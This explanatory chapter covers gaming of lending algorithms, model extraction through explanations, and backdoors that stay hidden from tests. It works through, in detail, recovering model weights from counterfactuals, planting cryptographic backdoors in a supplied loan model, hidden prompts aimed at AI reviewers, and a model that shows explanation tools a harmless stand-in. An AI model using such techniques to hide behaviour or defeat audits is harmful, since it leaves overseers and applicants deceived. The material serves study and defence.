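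The lender could leave the threshold alone and make gaming riskier. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (2026) identifies audit risk as the tool the standard model leaves out. Suppose a loan is worth 1 to an applicant, the lender investigates a quarter of the loans it approves, and anyone who misstated their income loses the loan and pays a penalty worth 3. The expected gain from misstating income is then 0.75 × 1 − 0.25 × 3 = 0, even before counting the effort. Nobody has a reason to do it, so the threshold can stay at 0 and honest applicants are no worse off. But audits only deter false statements, not working overtime or moving a balance into a partner's name.

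### Gaming or improvement

In this model every change counts as gaming, because the correct decision depends only on the features people started with. That is reasonable for an applicant who moves a debt to a partner. But another applicant might spend a year paying off the same debt and become a better risk. A threshold of 2 makes it harder to reward that progress, even though the lender should want applicants to pay off their debts.

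Both applicants report the same fall in debt, but they differ in whether the change also makes them more likely to repay. That is a question about cause and effect, which the lender's training data can't answer. In that data, borrowers with little debt usually repaid. Perhaps low debt makes repayment easier, because less of each month's salary goes to other creditors. Or perhaps careful people both avoid debt and repay their loans, in which case clearing someone's debts would not make them more likely to repay. A model trained on this data predicts equally well under either explanation until applicants start adapting to the model.

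To tell the explanations apart, the lender has to see what happens to defaults when debt changes for a reason unrelated to the borrower's character. For example, it could help a randomly chosen half of a group of willing borrowers pay down their cards, then compare how many in each half later default. *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, a 2020 paper by John Miller, Smitha Milli and Moritz Hardt, connects this kind of causal question to the problem of judging people who adapt to the rules.

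If the lender knows which features cause repayment, it can base its rule on those and welcome applicants' efforts to improve them. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020), in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, compare this to an exam that leads students to study and learn. In a later draft, *Training Machine Learning to Anticipate Manipulation* (2023), they say such a rule may predict less accurately. A feature that merely accompanies repayment, such as a long credit history, can be very informative as long as nobody is trying to change it.

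Gaming can also give the institution useful information, if the people who do it differ from those who don't. *Can Author Manipulation of AI Referees be Welfare Improving?* (Gans, 2025) models this with research papers that contain hidden prompts. If journals catch some of the prompts but not all, only authors with weak papers take the risk, so a hidden prompt is a sign of a weak paper. Reviewers respond by doing some of the reviews themselves. This helps only when AI reviews are easy to produce but not accurate enough. With better AI reviewers, journals should try to catch every prompt.

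### Paying people to act rich in Nairobi

Hardt and colleagues tested their algorithm on spam from a Brazilian social network, but they simulated the spammers' responses. Björkegren and colleagues ran what they believe was the first field experiment in which real people gamed a rule designed to withstand gaming. They have revised their analysis several times, so the figures here come from *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (2025) unless otherwise stated.

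The researchers recruited 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi and installed an app that recorded how they used their phones, including calls, texts and battery levels. The app imitated digital lenders that offer small loans on the basis of such data. At the time, 27 per cent of Kenyan adults had an outstanding loan of this kind. Financial regulations prevented the researchers from lending money, so they paid participants according to what the app predicted about them, such as their income. They already knew the correct answers, mostly from a survey, so they could calculate how far each payment was from the correct amount.

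In some weeks participants had no reason to change their behaviour, which showed how they normally used their phones. In other weeks the app rewarded or penalised a single behaviour, for example by paying 12 shillings (about 12 US cents) for every incoming call, which showed how easy that behaviour was to change. The number of texts sent responded 49 times as strongly to a payment as the number of people called during working hours. Participants at the 90th percentile of gaming ability found it about twice as easy to change their behaviour as those at the 10th, the same ratio as between the two loan applicants above.

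The researchers then used these measurements to build a rule that allows for gaming. They assumed that changing a behaviour by δ costs ½cδ², so that each further change is harder than the last. If the rule pays β for each unit, a person gains βδ − ½cδ², which is greatest at δ = β/c. An ordinary linear rule chooses its constant α and its weights β to minimise

E[(y − α − β′x)²]

where y is the correct payment and x is normal behaviour. The robust rule replaces x with the behaviour that the rule itself will produce:

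E[(y − α − β′(x + C⁻¹β))²]

C is the table of costs for all the behaviours, so C⁻¹β is the many-feature version of β/c.

If everyone could change their behaviour equally easily (the same c), gaming would hardly affect accuracy, because everyone's score would rise by the same amount and the institution could subtract that amount by adjusting α. Gaming harms accuracy because c differs between people in ways the institution can't see. With β = 1, someone with c = 1 raises the behaviour by one unit and someone with c = 0.5 raises it by two, so two people who used to look identical no longer do. The robust rule therefore tends to put less weight on behaviours that some people can change much more easily than others.

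Many companies instead keep their rule secret and retrain it when it stops working. Björkegren and colleagues simulated an unfavourable case for this approach. An ordinary rule had a squared error of 0.25 on its training data and about 4,200 once people responded to it. Retraining on the new behaviour reduced the error to about 1,490, but the next round raised it back to about 4,200, and it kept alternating between these two levels. The robust rule had a higher error than the ordinary one on the original data, at 7.27, but its error was 6.86 after people responded.

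In the last weeks of the experiment, participants could earn up to 1,000 shillings, about $10, if the app predicted that they had a certain characteristic, such as a high income. The researchers randomly assigned them to an ordinary or a robust rule, and either kept the rule secret or disclosed it. Each rule used at most three behaviours. Participants who were shown the rule saw the formula in plain language, with a calculator that showed what they would earn for different numbers of calls and texts. The ordinary income rule paid 0.625 cents for each call made and deducted 0.395 cents for each text sent. The robust rule cut the deduction for texts to 0.107 cents but kept most of the reward for calls, which were harder to change.

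The table gives the typical error in the weekly payments across all the characteristics tested (the root mean squared error).

| | Rule secret | Rule disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rule | $3.78 | $4.64 |
| Robust rule | $3.71 | $4.13 |

Disclosure increased the ordinary rule's error by 23 per cent. An institution that switched to the robust rule when it disclosed would see an error only 9.3 per cent higher than that of the secret ordinary rule. When both rules were secret, the robust rule had slightly less error than the ordinary one, so disclosure increased the robust rule's own error by 11 per cent.

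When people didn't know the rule, they mostly guessed wrong, and about 61 per cent of the estimated changes in their behaviour went in the opposite direction to the one the rule rewarded. When they knew the rule, about 75 per cent went in the rewarded direction, although most of these individual estimates were too imprecise to be statistically significant.

The ranking of the rules is more reliable than the exact percentages. Phone use explained less than 3 per cent of the variation in income, and even the smallest error in the table is about as large as the average payment, so none of the rules predicted well. For income alone, the difference between the two disclosed rules was not statistically significant. Björkegren and colleagues (2026) explain in their online appendix that they favoured characteristics for which the two rules differed clearly, which tends to select those most sensitive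 to gaming. The 23 per cent may therefore be higher than for a typical decision. On the other hand, participants had only a week to respond and a few dollars to gain, whereas real borrowers have more at stake and plenty of time to exchange tips.

### The case for secrecy

If disclosing a rule makes it less accurate, institutions have a reason to keep the rule secret. In *The Algorithm Game*, Bambauer and Zarsky (2018) describe credit scoring, hiring, criminal investigation and corporate reputation management as contests in which each side adapts to the other. In their account, an algorithm uses proxies to estimate a quality that is hard to measure. People change the proxies to get better treatment, and the operator then corrects the algorithm. On this view, an institution that publishes its proxies tells people what to change.

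Björkegren and colleagues cite research on Colombia, where local officials learned the rule that determined who qualified for a social programme. The manipulation that followed was equivalent to 7 per cent of the national health and social security budget.

Cofone and Strandburg reply in *Strategic Games and Algorithmic Secrecy* (2019) that people often exaggerate the danger of gaming. In an earlier draft, *Strategic Games and Algorithmic Transparency* (2019), they credit Bambauer and Zarsky with one of the few serious attempts to analyse gaming, but criticise them for not looking closely at when disclosure leads to it.

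In the loan example, publishing a feature does no harm if applicants can't change it, as with their age. It also does little harm if changing it takes a lot of money or effort, or if the change makes them a better borrower. Secrecy doesn't protect obvious proxies such as high income and low debt, because most applicants already know that lenders like them. Björkegren and colleagues cite research on Indonesia, where adding a census question about flat-screen televisions led people to under-report owning one by 16 per cent in a later survey, even though nobody had told them how the answer would count.

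Disclosure is most dangerous for features that are easy to change, have no effect on the outcome being predicted, and would not occur to an applicant. For example, applicants can send fewer texts to look rich, so the Kenyan experiment is probably close to the worst case. A lender that relies on verified income and debt risks less by publishing its rule than one that relies on phone records.

The risk of manipulation also depends on how much detail an institution discloses. Applicants learn very little from "We consider your debts", but they can use the exact weights and threshold to calculate the easiest change that would get them approved. The loan officers at the European bank could stop at a rating of 11 because they knew the cut-off. An institution that is legally required to disclose something may therefore still have some choice about how much detail to give.

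### When secrecy hurts the institution

Secrecy can also make an institution's own decisions worse. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (2021) analyses what happens when people respond to their best guess about a hidden rule. It defines the "price of opacity" as the increase in the institution's error compared with publishing the rule.

Suppose the lender has raised its threshold to 2 to allow for gaming but keeps it secret, and applicants believe it is 1. Someone with a true score of 0.5 spends 0.25 to reach 1, and the lender refuses them. Someone with a true score of 1.5 thinks they already qualify, changes nothing and is also refused. The lender loses every creditworthy applicant with a true score below 2. If applicants believe the threshold is 3, those with true scores between 0 and 1 give up, and the rest spend more than they need to. If the lender had published the threshold, it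 would have approved all of these people.

The same mistake helps a lender that has made no allowance for gaming. If the threshold is still 0 and applicants believe it is −0.5, the applicant with a true score of −1.4 spends just enough to reach −0.5, and the lender rightly refuses them. Secrecy therefore protects a naive rule but can ruin one that depends on applicants responding correctly. The paper works out the case where people guess too low and true scores follow a bell curve around 0. If the threshold is above 0 but people can still buy more points than that, the price of opacity is

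Φ(t_f) − Φ(t − t_f)

where t_f is the threshold, t is the most points that people can buy and Φ is the cumulative distribution of true scores. This is positive whenever t_f is more than half of t. In the loan example, where applicants can buy 2 points, secrecy would hurt the lender once it had raised its threshold above 1.

In Kenya, secrecy made both rules more accurate, so this theoretical harm did not appear. The two results are compatible because the app's payments rose smoothly with behaviour. A participant who misjudged the rule lost a few cents, while a loan applicant who misjudges a threshold loses the whole loan. Lending decisions usually have a threshold, so the theory may be a better guide to them than the Kenyan result, but nobody seems to have tested it on real borrowers.

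Secrecy probably also favours people with connections. An applicant whose broker has handled hundreds of cases will guess the threshold better than one who has never borrowed before, an advantage unrelated to whether either will repay the loan. Uncertainty discourages some gaming, because cautious people are less willing to spend money on a change that may not work, but it discourages real improvements for the same reason.

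An institution also can't count on keeping its rules secret. Hardt and colleagues point out that rules leak and that outsiders can often work them out from the decisions. Björkegren and colleagues cite a 2015 Bloomberg report about a fraudster who used 30 SIM cards to study the approvals of a digital lender in Africa. After several months, the fraudster worked out the algorithm, took $30,000 in one day and disappeared.

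A lender that prefers secrecy should therefore still choose a rule that would still work if disclosed. In Kenya, the robust rule was at least as accurate as the ordinary one while both were secret. Once participants knew the rules, the robust rule's error was 11 per cent lower than the ordinary rule's.

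## How explanations help attackers copy a model

Even a lender that keeps its rules secret reveals something about them with every decision. In model extraction, an attacker collects a model's answers and uses them to build a working copy. The fraudster with 30 SIM cards did roughly this by hand, and the researchers who got past Proofpoint's email filter did it with software. When a lender also explains its decisions, each answer contains more information, so the attacker may need fewer answers.

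### Why anyone would copy a model

Thieves copy a model to use or sell it without paying for the data and work behind the original. Fraudsters copy it so that they can test thousands of false applications on their own computer without the lender noticing, and use its gradient to refine them as a white-box attacker would. They then submit only the application that works.

The two need different kinds of copy, as Aïvodji, Bolot and Gambs (2020) explain in *Model extraction from counterfactual explanations*. A thief wants the copy to be accurate. A fraudster wants it to decide as the original does, mistakes included, which is called fidelity:

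fidelity = (1/n) · Σᵢ 1[f̂(xᵢ) = f(xᵢ)]

Here f is the original, f̂ is the copy, and the sum counts how many of n test inputs get the same answer from both. Suppose both models decide 80 per cent of cases correctly but make their mistakes on different people. They then disagree on 40 per cent of cases, so the copy's fidelity is 60 per cent. A thief who wants an accurate model might be satisfied with this copy, but a fraudster would not be, because they need to predict what the original will decide.

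### What each kind of explanation returns

Explanations of a single decision come in several forms. The table shows four of them for the refused applicant with the values (0.5, 0.6, 0.4), assuming each feature follows a bell curve.

| Explanation | What it returns | For the refused applicant |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | How much the score changes for a small change in each feature | (2, −3, 1) |
| SHAP | How far each feature moved this score from the average score | Income +1.0, debt −1.8, history +0.4 |
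| LIME | A range around each feature's value, with a weight for being in that range | Debt between 0 and 0.67 counts against; income between 0 and 0.67 counts in favour |
| Counterfactual | A nearby input that would have received a different decision | (0.7, 0.3, 0.5) |

SHAP uses Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a result among the players who produced it. For a linear model with independent features, each Shapley value is a feature's weight times the feature's difference from its average. The three values here add up to −0.4, the difference between the applicant's score of −1.4 and the average score of −1.

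LIME makes many altered versions of the application, has the model score them, and fits a simple model to the scores. By default, it divides each continuous feature into four ranges at the quartiles of some background data. For a standard bell curve, those quartiles are −0.67, 0 and 0.67.

### Copying the loan model

If the lender's website shows exact scores, an attacker can work out the three weights from four well-chosen queries, as in the earlier evasion example, and then calculate the constant from any one of the scores.

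If the website also shows the gradient, one query is enough. The gradient is the three weights, and subtracting the weighted inputs from the score gives the constant, −1.4 − (1.0 − 1.8 + 0.4) = −1. Showing a probability p instead of a score doesn't help the lender much. In a logistic regression, the gradient of p is the weights multiplied by p(1 − p). The refused applicant would see a probability of 0.198 and a gradient of (0.317, −0.476, 0.159), and dividing by 0.198 × 0.802 recovers the weights.

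The nearest counterfactual reveals the decision rule without any score. Subtracting the application from the counterfactual gives (0.2, −0.3, 0.1), which points in the direction (2, −3, 1). The shortest path to a flat boundary meets it at a right angle, so this direction gives the relative weights. The counterfactual lies on the boundary, and 2 × 0.7 − 3 × 0.3 + 0.5 = 1, so the lender's exact rule is to approve anyone with 2x₁ − 3x₂ + x₃ ≥ 1. The attacker can't tell whether the lender multiplies all its scores by ten, but that would not change any decision.

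Otto, Kurtz and colleagues (2026) prove in *Linear Model Extraction via Factual and Counterfactual Queries* that one counterfactual is enough to copy a linear model with any number of features, as long as the measure of distance is smooth, like straight-line distance. Other measures reveal less. If the lender looks for the smallest total change, the applicant receives (0.5, 0.133, 0.4), which shows that debt has the largest weight, but not how the lender weighs income against history. One more query than the number of features is then enough, so four queries are enough for this lender.

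These proofs assume that the lender answers any query, even an unrealistic one, with an exact counterfactual. A real service would probably round the figures and avoid suggesting that someone change their age.

An attacker who can't choose the queries can still learn from old decisions. If a linear model refuses applicant A and approves applicant B, it must also refuse anyone beyond A on the straight line from B through A. Otto and colleagues show how to combine many such facts. A broker with hundreds of past clients could use their method to predict some decisions with certainty, without knowing any of the model's weights.

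### Early attacks on larger models

*Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations* (Milli, Schmidt and colleagues, 2018) extended the gradient attack to neural networks. A simple network with one hidden layer acts as a different linear model in each region of its input space, so its gradient is constant within a region and jumps at the border. The attacker finds each jump by binary search along a line through the space. The difference between the gradients on either side gives the weights of one hidden unit, except for their sign, which the attacker determines with a few more queries. The number of queries depends on the number of hidden units but not on the number of input features.

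For more complex networks, researchers trained a copy to match the original's gradients as well as its answers. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, a copy reached 95 per cent accuracy with 10 gradient queries, compared with 1,000 queries that returned only the model's output. One reason is that a gradient contains a number for each of an MNIST image's 784 pixels. The saving was smaller for more complex models, with gradients reducing the number of queries about tenfold for two large networks that classify photographs.

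Two years later, Aïvodji and colleagues copied neural networks using counterfactuals. Their attacker submits a record, receives a counterfactual, and trains a copy on both, with opposite labels. One of their datasets, Adult, contains records of 48,842 people from the 1994 US census and is used to predict who earns more than $50,000. With 1,000 queries on this dataset, the copy agreed with the original about 94 per cent of the time when the attacker had realistic records, about 93 per cent when the attacker knew how each feature was distributed but not how the features were related, and 84 to 86 per cent when the attacker knew nothing about the data.

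A copy trained without counterfactuals on 8,059 queries had a fidelity of only 81 per cent, but this comparison is probably unfair. That copy was right about people's incomes 76 per cent of the time, about what it would score by predicting a low income for everyone. If that is what it did, a copy can reach 81 per cent fidelity on this data without learning anything. A fidelity of 93 per cent is still a good result, but 84 to 86 per cent is only three to five points above what a copy would get that way.

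*AUTOLYCUS* (Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday, 2023) introduced an attack that uses LIME and SHAP, explanation tools that several large cloud providers offer. The attacker starts with a few realistic records and changes the features that the explanation ranks highest. LIME groups feature values into bins, so the attacker moves each feature just past the edge of its bin. With SHAP, which has no bins, the attacker has to choose how far to move each feature. The attacker then trains a copy on all the model's answers.

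Against a decision tree trained on the Adult dataset, Autolycus reached a fidelity of 93.7 per cent with 1,000 queries. An older attack needed 18,323 queries but copied the tree exactly, so Autolycus needed fewer queries partly because its copy was inexact.

### What attackers can work out for themselves

These attacks worked, but an attack can use an explanation without needing it. In *CUTPURSE*, Magara, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined the parts of Autolycus separately to see which ones mattered. They tested all 30 combinations of five model types and six tabular datasets, and retrained each target model on ten different splits of the data.

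They first replaced the explanation's ranking of features with a random choice. On average, this made no clear difference. Choosing features by SHAP ranking rather than at random changed fidelity by −0.16 percentage points (95 per cent interval −1.77 to 1.35), and the result for LIME was similar. The ranking helped in some cases. It raised fidelity by 9.8 points for a decision tree that classifies mushrooms, but lowered it by 11.2 points for a logistic regression on the same data.

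LIME's bin edges were more useful, adding 6.7 points on average and up to 41 on a crop dataset. But the default edges are quartiles of the background data and contain no information about the model. Anyone with a sample of loan applicants can calculate −0.67, 0 and 0.67 without asking the lender. In the 12 combinations where the edges had clearly helped, edges calculated from the attacker's own data worked about as well. On the crop data, one example of each of the 17 crops was usually enough to calculate them.

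Magara and colleagues then built Cutpurse, an attack that never requests an explanation. It calculates its own bin edges and combines known records to reach unexplored regions. It also takes pairs of records with different answers and repeatedly halves the distance between them to approach the decision boundary. The table shows the average fidelity over all 30 combinations.

| Attack | Feature ranking | Bin edges | Fidelity (%) |
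|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | None | None | 68.8 |
| Autolycus without bin edges | From the service | None | 69.6 |
| Autolycus | From the service | From the service | 76.3 |
| The same search without explanations | None | Attacker's own | 76.8 |
| Cutpurse | None | Attacker's own | 80.1 |

Cutpurse's lead over Autolycus comes from a better search, so it doesn't measure how much the explanations disclosed. On the two datasets with only categorical features, Cutpurse did 2.5 points worse than Autolycus.

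The attacker in these tests had data from the right population, saw the model's probabilities as well as its decisions, and trained a copy of the same type as the original. When the attacker's data left out most of the classes, such as 11 of the 17 crops, the service's bin edges worked better than the attacker's own, by 5.4 points on average. The experiments covered only default LIME and SHAP on tabular data and did not include neural networks.

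The results therefore don't show that gradients or counterfactuals are safe to release. Both depend on the model, so an attacker can't calculate them from a sample of applicants. They are valuable to an attacker because estimating them from the model's ordinary answers takes more queries.

SHAP may also disclose more than these tests suggest, because Autolycus uses only the ranking of the features, not their exact SHAP values. In the loan example, dividing the SHAP values (1.0, −1.8, 0.4) by the applicant's features (0.5, 0.6, 0.4) gives the weights 2, −3 and 1. This works for exact SHAP values of a linear model whose features each average zero. Services usually return approximations, and no such shortcut exists for more complex models.

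### Five ways to get an explanation

Magara and colleagues could isolate the effect of an explanation because they changed one thing at a time. In *SoK* (short for "systematisation of knowledge"), a review of 25 studies, Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2026) turn this into a general measure of added leakage:

Δ = M(A | o, e, K, Q) − M(A | o, K, Q)

M is the success of attack A, measured for example by fidelity. The attacker sees the model's answers o, knows K in advance and may send Q queries. The two terms differ only in the explanation e. Many studies also change the search method or the attacker's data when they add an explanation, so their results can't show how much the explanation contributed.

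The review, by the researchers who built Autolycus, also lists five ways attackers obtain explanations. The examples and controls below apply these five ways to the lender.

| Source of the explanation | Example | What the lender can control |
|---|---|---|
| The system itself | An applicant asks why the lender refused the loan | The detail of explanations and the number of queries |
| The attacker's own calculation | A fraudster trains a copy and explains its decisions | The detail of the model's answers |
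| Another person's report | A thief steals refusal letters from a broker's inbox | Who can read reports, and how long anyone keeps them |
| Inside access | An employee uses gradients saved during training | Staff permissions |
| A published summary | The lender publishes a small decision tree that imitates its model | What it tests before publishing |

Turning off explanations on the website closes only the first of these. A published summary is especially hard to control, because the lender cannot take it back or limit how often people use it.

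### Risks to borrowers and applicants

Explanations can also help an attacker work out whether a particular person's record was in the training data, an attack called membership inference. For a lender, this could reveal who has borrowed from it. Models often make more confident predictions on records they were trained on, so those records tend to lie further from the decision boundary. The distance from a record to its nearest counterfactual can therefore indicate that the record was in the training data.

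These attacks vary greatly in how well they work. Oksuz and colleagues describe an attack on home-equity credit data that recognised 5.13 per cent of the training records while wrongly flagging 1 per cent of other records. In several tests on two other datasets, the same kind of attack did little better than guessing. A stronger attack on image models used explanations to decide which parts of a picture to alter, but a version without explanations also beat older methods, so the explanations account for only part of its advantage.

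Model inversion reconstructs private information about a person. Suppose a thief who has already copied the lender's weights steals the refused applicant's SHAP report. Dividing the SHAP values (1.0, −1.8, 0.4) by the weights (2, −3, 1) gives the applicant's income, debt and credit history (0.5, 0.6, 0.4). Toma and Kikuchi, whose work the review covers, proved that this reconstruction is exact for linear models with exact SHAP values. Luo, Jiang and Xiao used their own queries to learn how features and explanations were related, then reconstructed features approximately from reports produced with Google, Microsoft and IBM tools.

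The applicant in this example never got a loan, so their record might not be in the training data, and protecting that data would not have helped them. Explanations can also reveal attributes that the model never received as input. In another study in the review, attackers inferred race or sex from the explanations of such models, because those attributes were correlated with features the models did use.

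Some explanation methods use a real record from the training data as an example or counterfactual. Allana, Kankanhalli and Dara (2025), in *Privacy Risks and Preservation Methods in Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, warn that this can breach people's privacy. For example, a refused applicant could receive a successful applicant's financial details.

### Limiting what explanations disclose

Query limits work best against attacks that need hundreds or thousands of queries, but they cannot stop someone who copies a linear model from one exact counterfactual. Aïvodji and colleagues note that their attacker can also prepare all the queries in advance and spread them over many accounts, so they look like ordinary use. A lender that verifies every applicant's identity is better protected against this tactic than a website where anyone can open an account, but a broker with many real clients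 could still collect enough answers.

Coarser explanations disclose less about the model. For example, "Your debts are too high for your income" reveals that higher debt and lower income count against an applicant, but not by how much. However, the applicant also learns less about what to change, and may be legally entitled to a more detailed explanation.

Otto and colleagues' results suggest a compromise: recommending changes that go past the boundary by a small margin. The applicant gets safer advice, because a small change in their circumstances won't turn the approval back into a refusal. Copying the model also takes about twice as many queries, even if the attacker knows the size of the margin, though for a linear model that may mean two queries instead of one.

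Leaving details out of explanations helps only if the attacker can't replace them. For a logistic regression on the crop data, withholding LIME's bin edges cut the fidelity of Autolycus's copy from 80.4 to 39.5 per cent. Cutpurse reached 91.6 per cent on the same model without using any explanations. Anyone who tested this defence only against Autolycus would have badly overestimated its protection.

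Random noise has a mixed record as a defense. When Oksuz and colleagues added noise to the bin edges that Autolycus received, the copied models got slightly better, because the noise spread the queries more widely. Much stronger noise produced impossible ranges, which would be useless to honest applicants too. Milli and colleagues found that averaging the gradient over several noisy versions of an input, a common way to make gradients easier to read, hardly slowed their attack. Attackers can also reduce noise that changes with every request. If they request the same explanation 100 times and average the results, the noise shrinks to a tenth of its size.

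Noise designed for a specific threat can work better. The 2026 review describes a combination of clipping, masking and noise that reduced membership leakage by 46.5 to 95 per cent and made the explanations at most 3.3 per cent less useful on average. Differential privacy, which adds measured noise during training so that no single record affects the model much, also limits membership inference. It doesn't stop anyone from copying the model, and it doesn't protect an applicant whose report leaks.

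For leaked reports, the lender needs ordinary access control. It can encrypt reports, log who opens them and delete them when nobody needs them any more. It can also give a supervisor the full SHAP values and applicants a shorter explanation. None of this stops an attacker from learning from their own applications. (Nor does it show that an explanation is true, since an operator can falsify one.)

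### Kerckhoffs's principle

In 1883, the Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy captures the system, as long as the key stays secret. Cryptographers still follow this principle. They publish their designs so that other experts can look for flaws, and keep only the key secret.

A model's weights make a poor cryptographic key. A good key is random, but the weights depend on the training data, so a competitor with similar data can train a similar model without sending any queries. A good key is also easy to replace, while retraining a model on the same records produces much the same rule. Finally, a good cipher reveals nothing useful about its key in normal operation, but a model's answers gradually reveal its weights, with or without explanations.

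The lender should therefore assume that a determined attacker has a copy of its model, and rely on defences that still work in that case, such as checking debts against a credit register. Kerckhoffs's principle applies to that extent. But a well-designed cipher stays just as secure when its design becomes public, whereas publishing a model's weights can make it easier to evade or game, as the Nairobi experiment showed. Keeping the weights secret is still worthwhile if it has few drawbacks, because attackers then need time and queries to make a copy.

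The lender can also choose at random which loans to audit, which creates a secret that works more like a key. Applicants may know the formula, the threshold and that the lender audits a quarter of the loans it approves, but they can't know whether theirs will be among them. If the list of loans to audit leaks, the lender can draw a new one.

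## Why inspection and explanations do not prove a system secure

Letting outsiders inspect a model helps some attackers, but it might also help honest people notice tampering. A bank could have experts read its model's weights, and a regulator could ask for explanations or submit test applications. These checks catch many accidental faults, but they work much less well against tampering by the model's builder, who knows what inspectors look for and can prepare for it.

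### A loan model with a secret key

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that hires an outside company, "Snoogle", to train its loan model. The model does well on records the bank held back for testing. But Snoogle has kept a secret key that lets it get any application approved by changing a few of the least significant digits. It sells these changes to borrowers as a "profile-cleaning" service. Unlike the beekeeping backdoor, which had one fixed trigger that anyone could use once they knew it, Snoogle's backdoor has a different trigger for every application, and only Snoogle can calculate it.

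The method relies on digital signatures. The owner of a secret key can sign any message, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, but nobody can feasibly forge one without the secret key.

Snoogle first trains an honest model h, which returns 1 for approval and −1 for refusal. It divides each application into the main content w, a single bit y, and a stretch of unimportant digits σ that is long enough to hold a signature. It then adds a signature check that runs alongside h:

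h̃(w, y, σ) = (−1)^y if σ is a valid signature of (w, y), and h(w, y, σ) otherwise

To get a client approved, Snoogle sets y to 0, signs (w, 0) with the secret key and writes the signature into σ. The check succeeds, and the model returns (−1)⁰ = 1. Setting y to 1 and signing (w, 1) instead would get any client refused.

Testing won't reveal the backdoor, because an ordinary application practically never contains a valid signature. Goldwasser and colleagues first describe a simpler check, in which n groups of inputs must each match a secret bit. An application passes by chance with probability 2⁻ⁿ, so with n = 128, a billion test applications would have about one chance in 3 × 10²⁹ of triggering the backdoor. Anyone who reads the code for this check can copy the secret bits and use them. With a signature, the code contains only the public key, so reading all of it doesn't let anyone find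 an application on which h̃ and h differ. A reader might well notice that a loan model contains a signature check, though, so the proof of secrecy covers only people who can only submit queries.

The backdoor also needs inputs large enough to hold a signature. A common type of signature is 512 bits long, more than the spare digits of three numbers can hold, so a long form or a scanned document would suit Snoogle better than the three-input loan model. Further training may not remove the backdoor either. Anyone can rewrite a neural network, by adding one extra layer, so that gradient-based training leaves it unchanged, although a bank that tried to retrain such a model would notice that the training had no effect.

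### A backdoor that survives a reading of the weights

For two simple kinds of neural network, Snoogle can hide a backdoor even from someone who has all the weights and the training data. One kind, based on random Fourier features, computes

h(x) = sign(Σᵢ wᵢ · cos(2π(gᵢ·x + bᵢ)))

The training method draws the numbers gᵢ and bᵢ at random, keeps them fixed and learns only the weights wᵢ. Snoogle follows this method exactly, on the bank's own data, except that it rigs the random draw. The rigged gᵢ look like ordinary draws from a bell curve, but Snoogle knows a small change k to the application that shifts every gᵢ·x by about half a cycle of the cosine. A half-cycle shift negates each cosine, so adding k to an application reverses the sign of the sum and the decision.

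Any efficient method for telling the rigged numbers from ordinary ones would solve certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. The proof assumes that these problems are too hard even for quantum computers. A similar backdoor works in networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, a common building block. In that case, the assumption is that a faint pattern involving only a few variables is hard to find in noisy data.

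This attack works even if the bank demands a mathematical proof that Snoogle ran the agreed method on the agreed data, because Snoogle could truthfully supply one. Seeing the random numbers wouldn't help the bank either, because they look random. To prevent the attack, the bank would have to supply the numbers itself or get them from a source that Snoogle doesn't control.

### What "undetectable" means

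Suppose A is any efficient test that returns 1 when it judges a model to contain a backdoor. The backdoor is undetectable if

|Pr[A(h̃) = 1] − Pr[A(h) = 1]|

shrinks faster than 1/n, 1/n², 1/n³ and so on as n, which sets the strength of the cryptography, grows. In other words, A flags the tampered models hardly more often than honest ones from the same training method. The guarantee depends on whether A can only submit queries or can also read the weights.

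| | Signature backdoor | Random-number backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Any | Two kinds of network with one hidden layer of random weights |
| Undetectable through queries | Yes | Yes |
| Undetectable from the weights | Not proved | Yes |
| Reusable by someone who sees it in use | No | Yes, because k is the same for every application |
| Assumption | Nobody can forge signatures | Lattice problems, or finding faint patterns, are hard |

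These proofs do not show that a backdoor could hide from someone who reads the weights of a deep network with all its layers trained, or of boosted decision trees. An inspector might find a backdoor in such a model, but failing to find one would not prove that the model has none.

How the attacker got in also matters. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that an attacker who can only poison labels can't get this kind of protection. If 1,000 labelled examples are enough to teach the model a trigger rule, a defender with 1,000 labelled examples can run the same training and learn the rule too. If the rule is too hard to learn, the poisoning fails. In experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the defender could learn every backdoor that worked for the attacker.

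However, the defender needs examples of inputs that set off the backdoor, and a bank may not have any until after a fraud. Kaneko's result also doesn't apply to Snoogle, because Snoogle writes the weights and draws the random numbers. A supplier can therefore hide a backdoor better than a contractor who mislabels records.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) compare their defence to hand-washing, which removes germs without anyone having to see them. The bank submits other, random applications to the model and uses the results to work out the answer for the suspicious application. It never relies on the model's own answer to that application.

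Suppose repayment follows a nearly linear rule, and the bank wants to score an applicant with the values (0.5, 0.6, 0.4). In a simplified version of the method, the bank picks two invented applicants whose average is this one, such as (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1.2, 0.8). The loan formula gives them scores of 1 and −3.8, which average −1.4, the score the applicant should get. If Snoogle had hidden a signature in the applicant's spare digits, neither invented application would contain it. The bank repeats this with many random pairs and combines the results so that a few corrupted scores don't matter.

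The guarantee holds no matter how Snoogle built the model, as long as the model passes an ordinary accuracy test. But the correct answers must be close to a linear function, a polynomial or a rule from a simple class that includes shallow decision trees. A bank that buys a complicated model presumably believes that repayment doesn't follow such a simple rule, so the defence may be unavailable in the cases where the bank most wants it.

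Randomised smoothing, which adds noise to each application, needs weaker assumptions about the correct answers. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues showed that it can neutralise backdoors that rely on small enough changes. But if Snoogle knows how much noise the bank adds, it can design a backdoor that relies on larger changes.

### A biased model with harmless explanations

The company that runs a model can also design it so that its explanations mislead. LIME and SHAP both test the model on altered applications, many of which look unlike any real one. A lender can train a detector to recognise them and then combine two models:

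e(x) = f(x) if x looks like a real application, and ψ(x) otherwise

Here f is biased and ψ is harmless. Real applicants get f's decisions, while the explanation tool mostly measures ψ.

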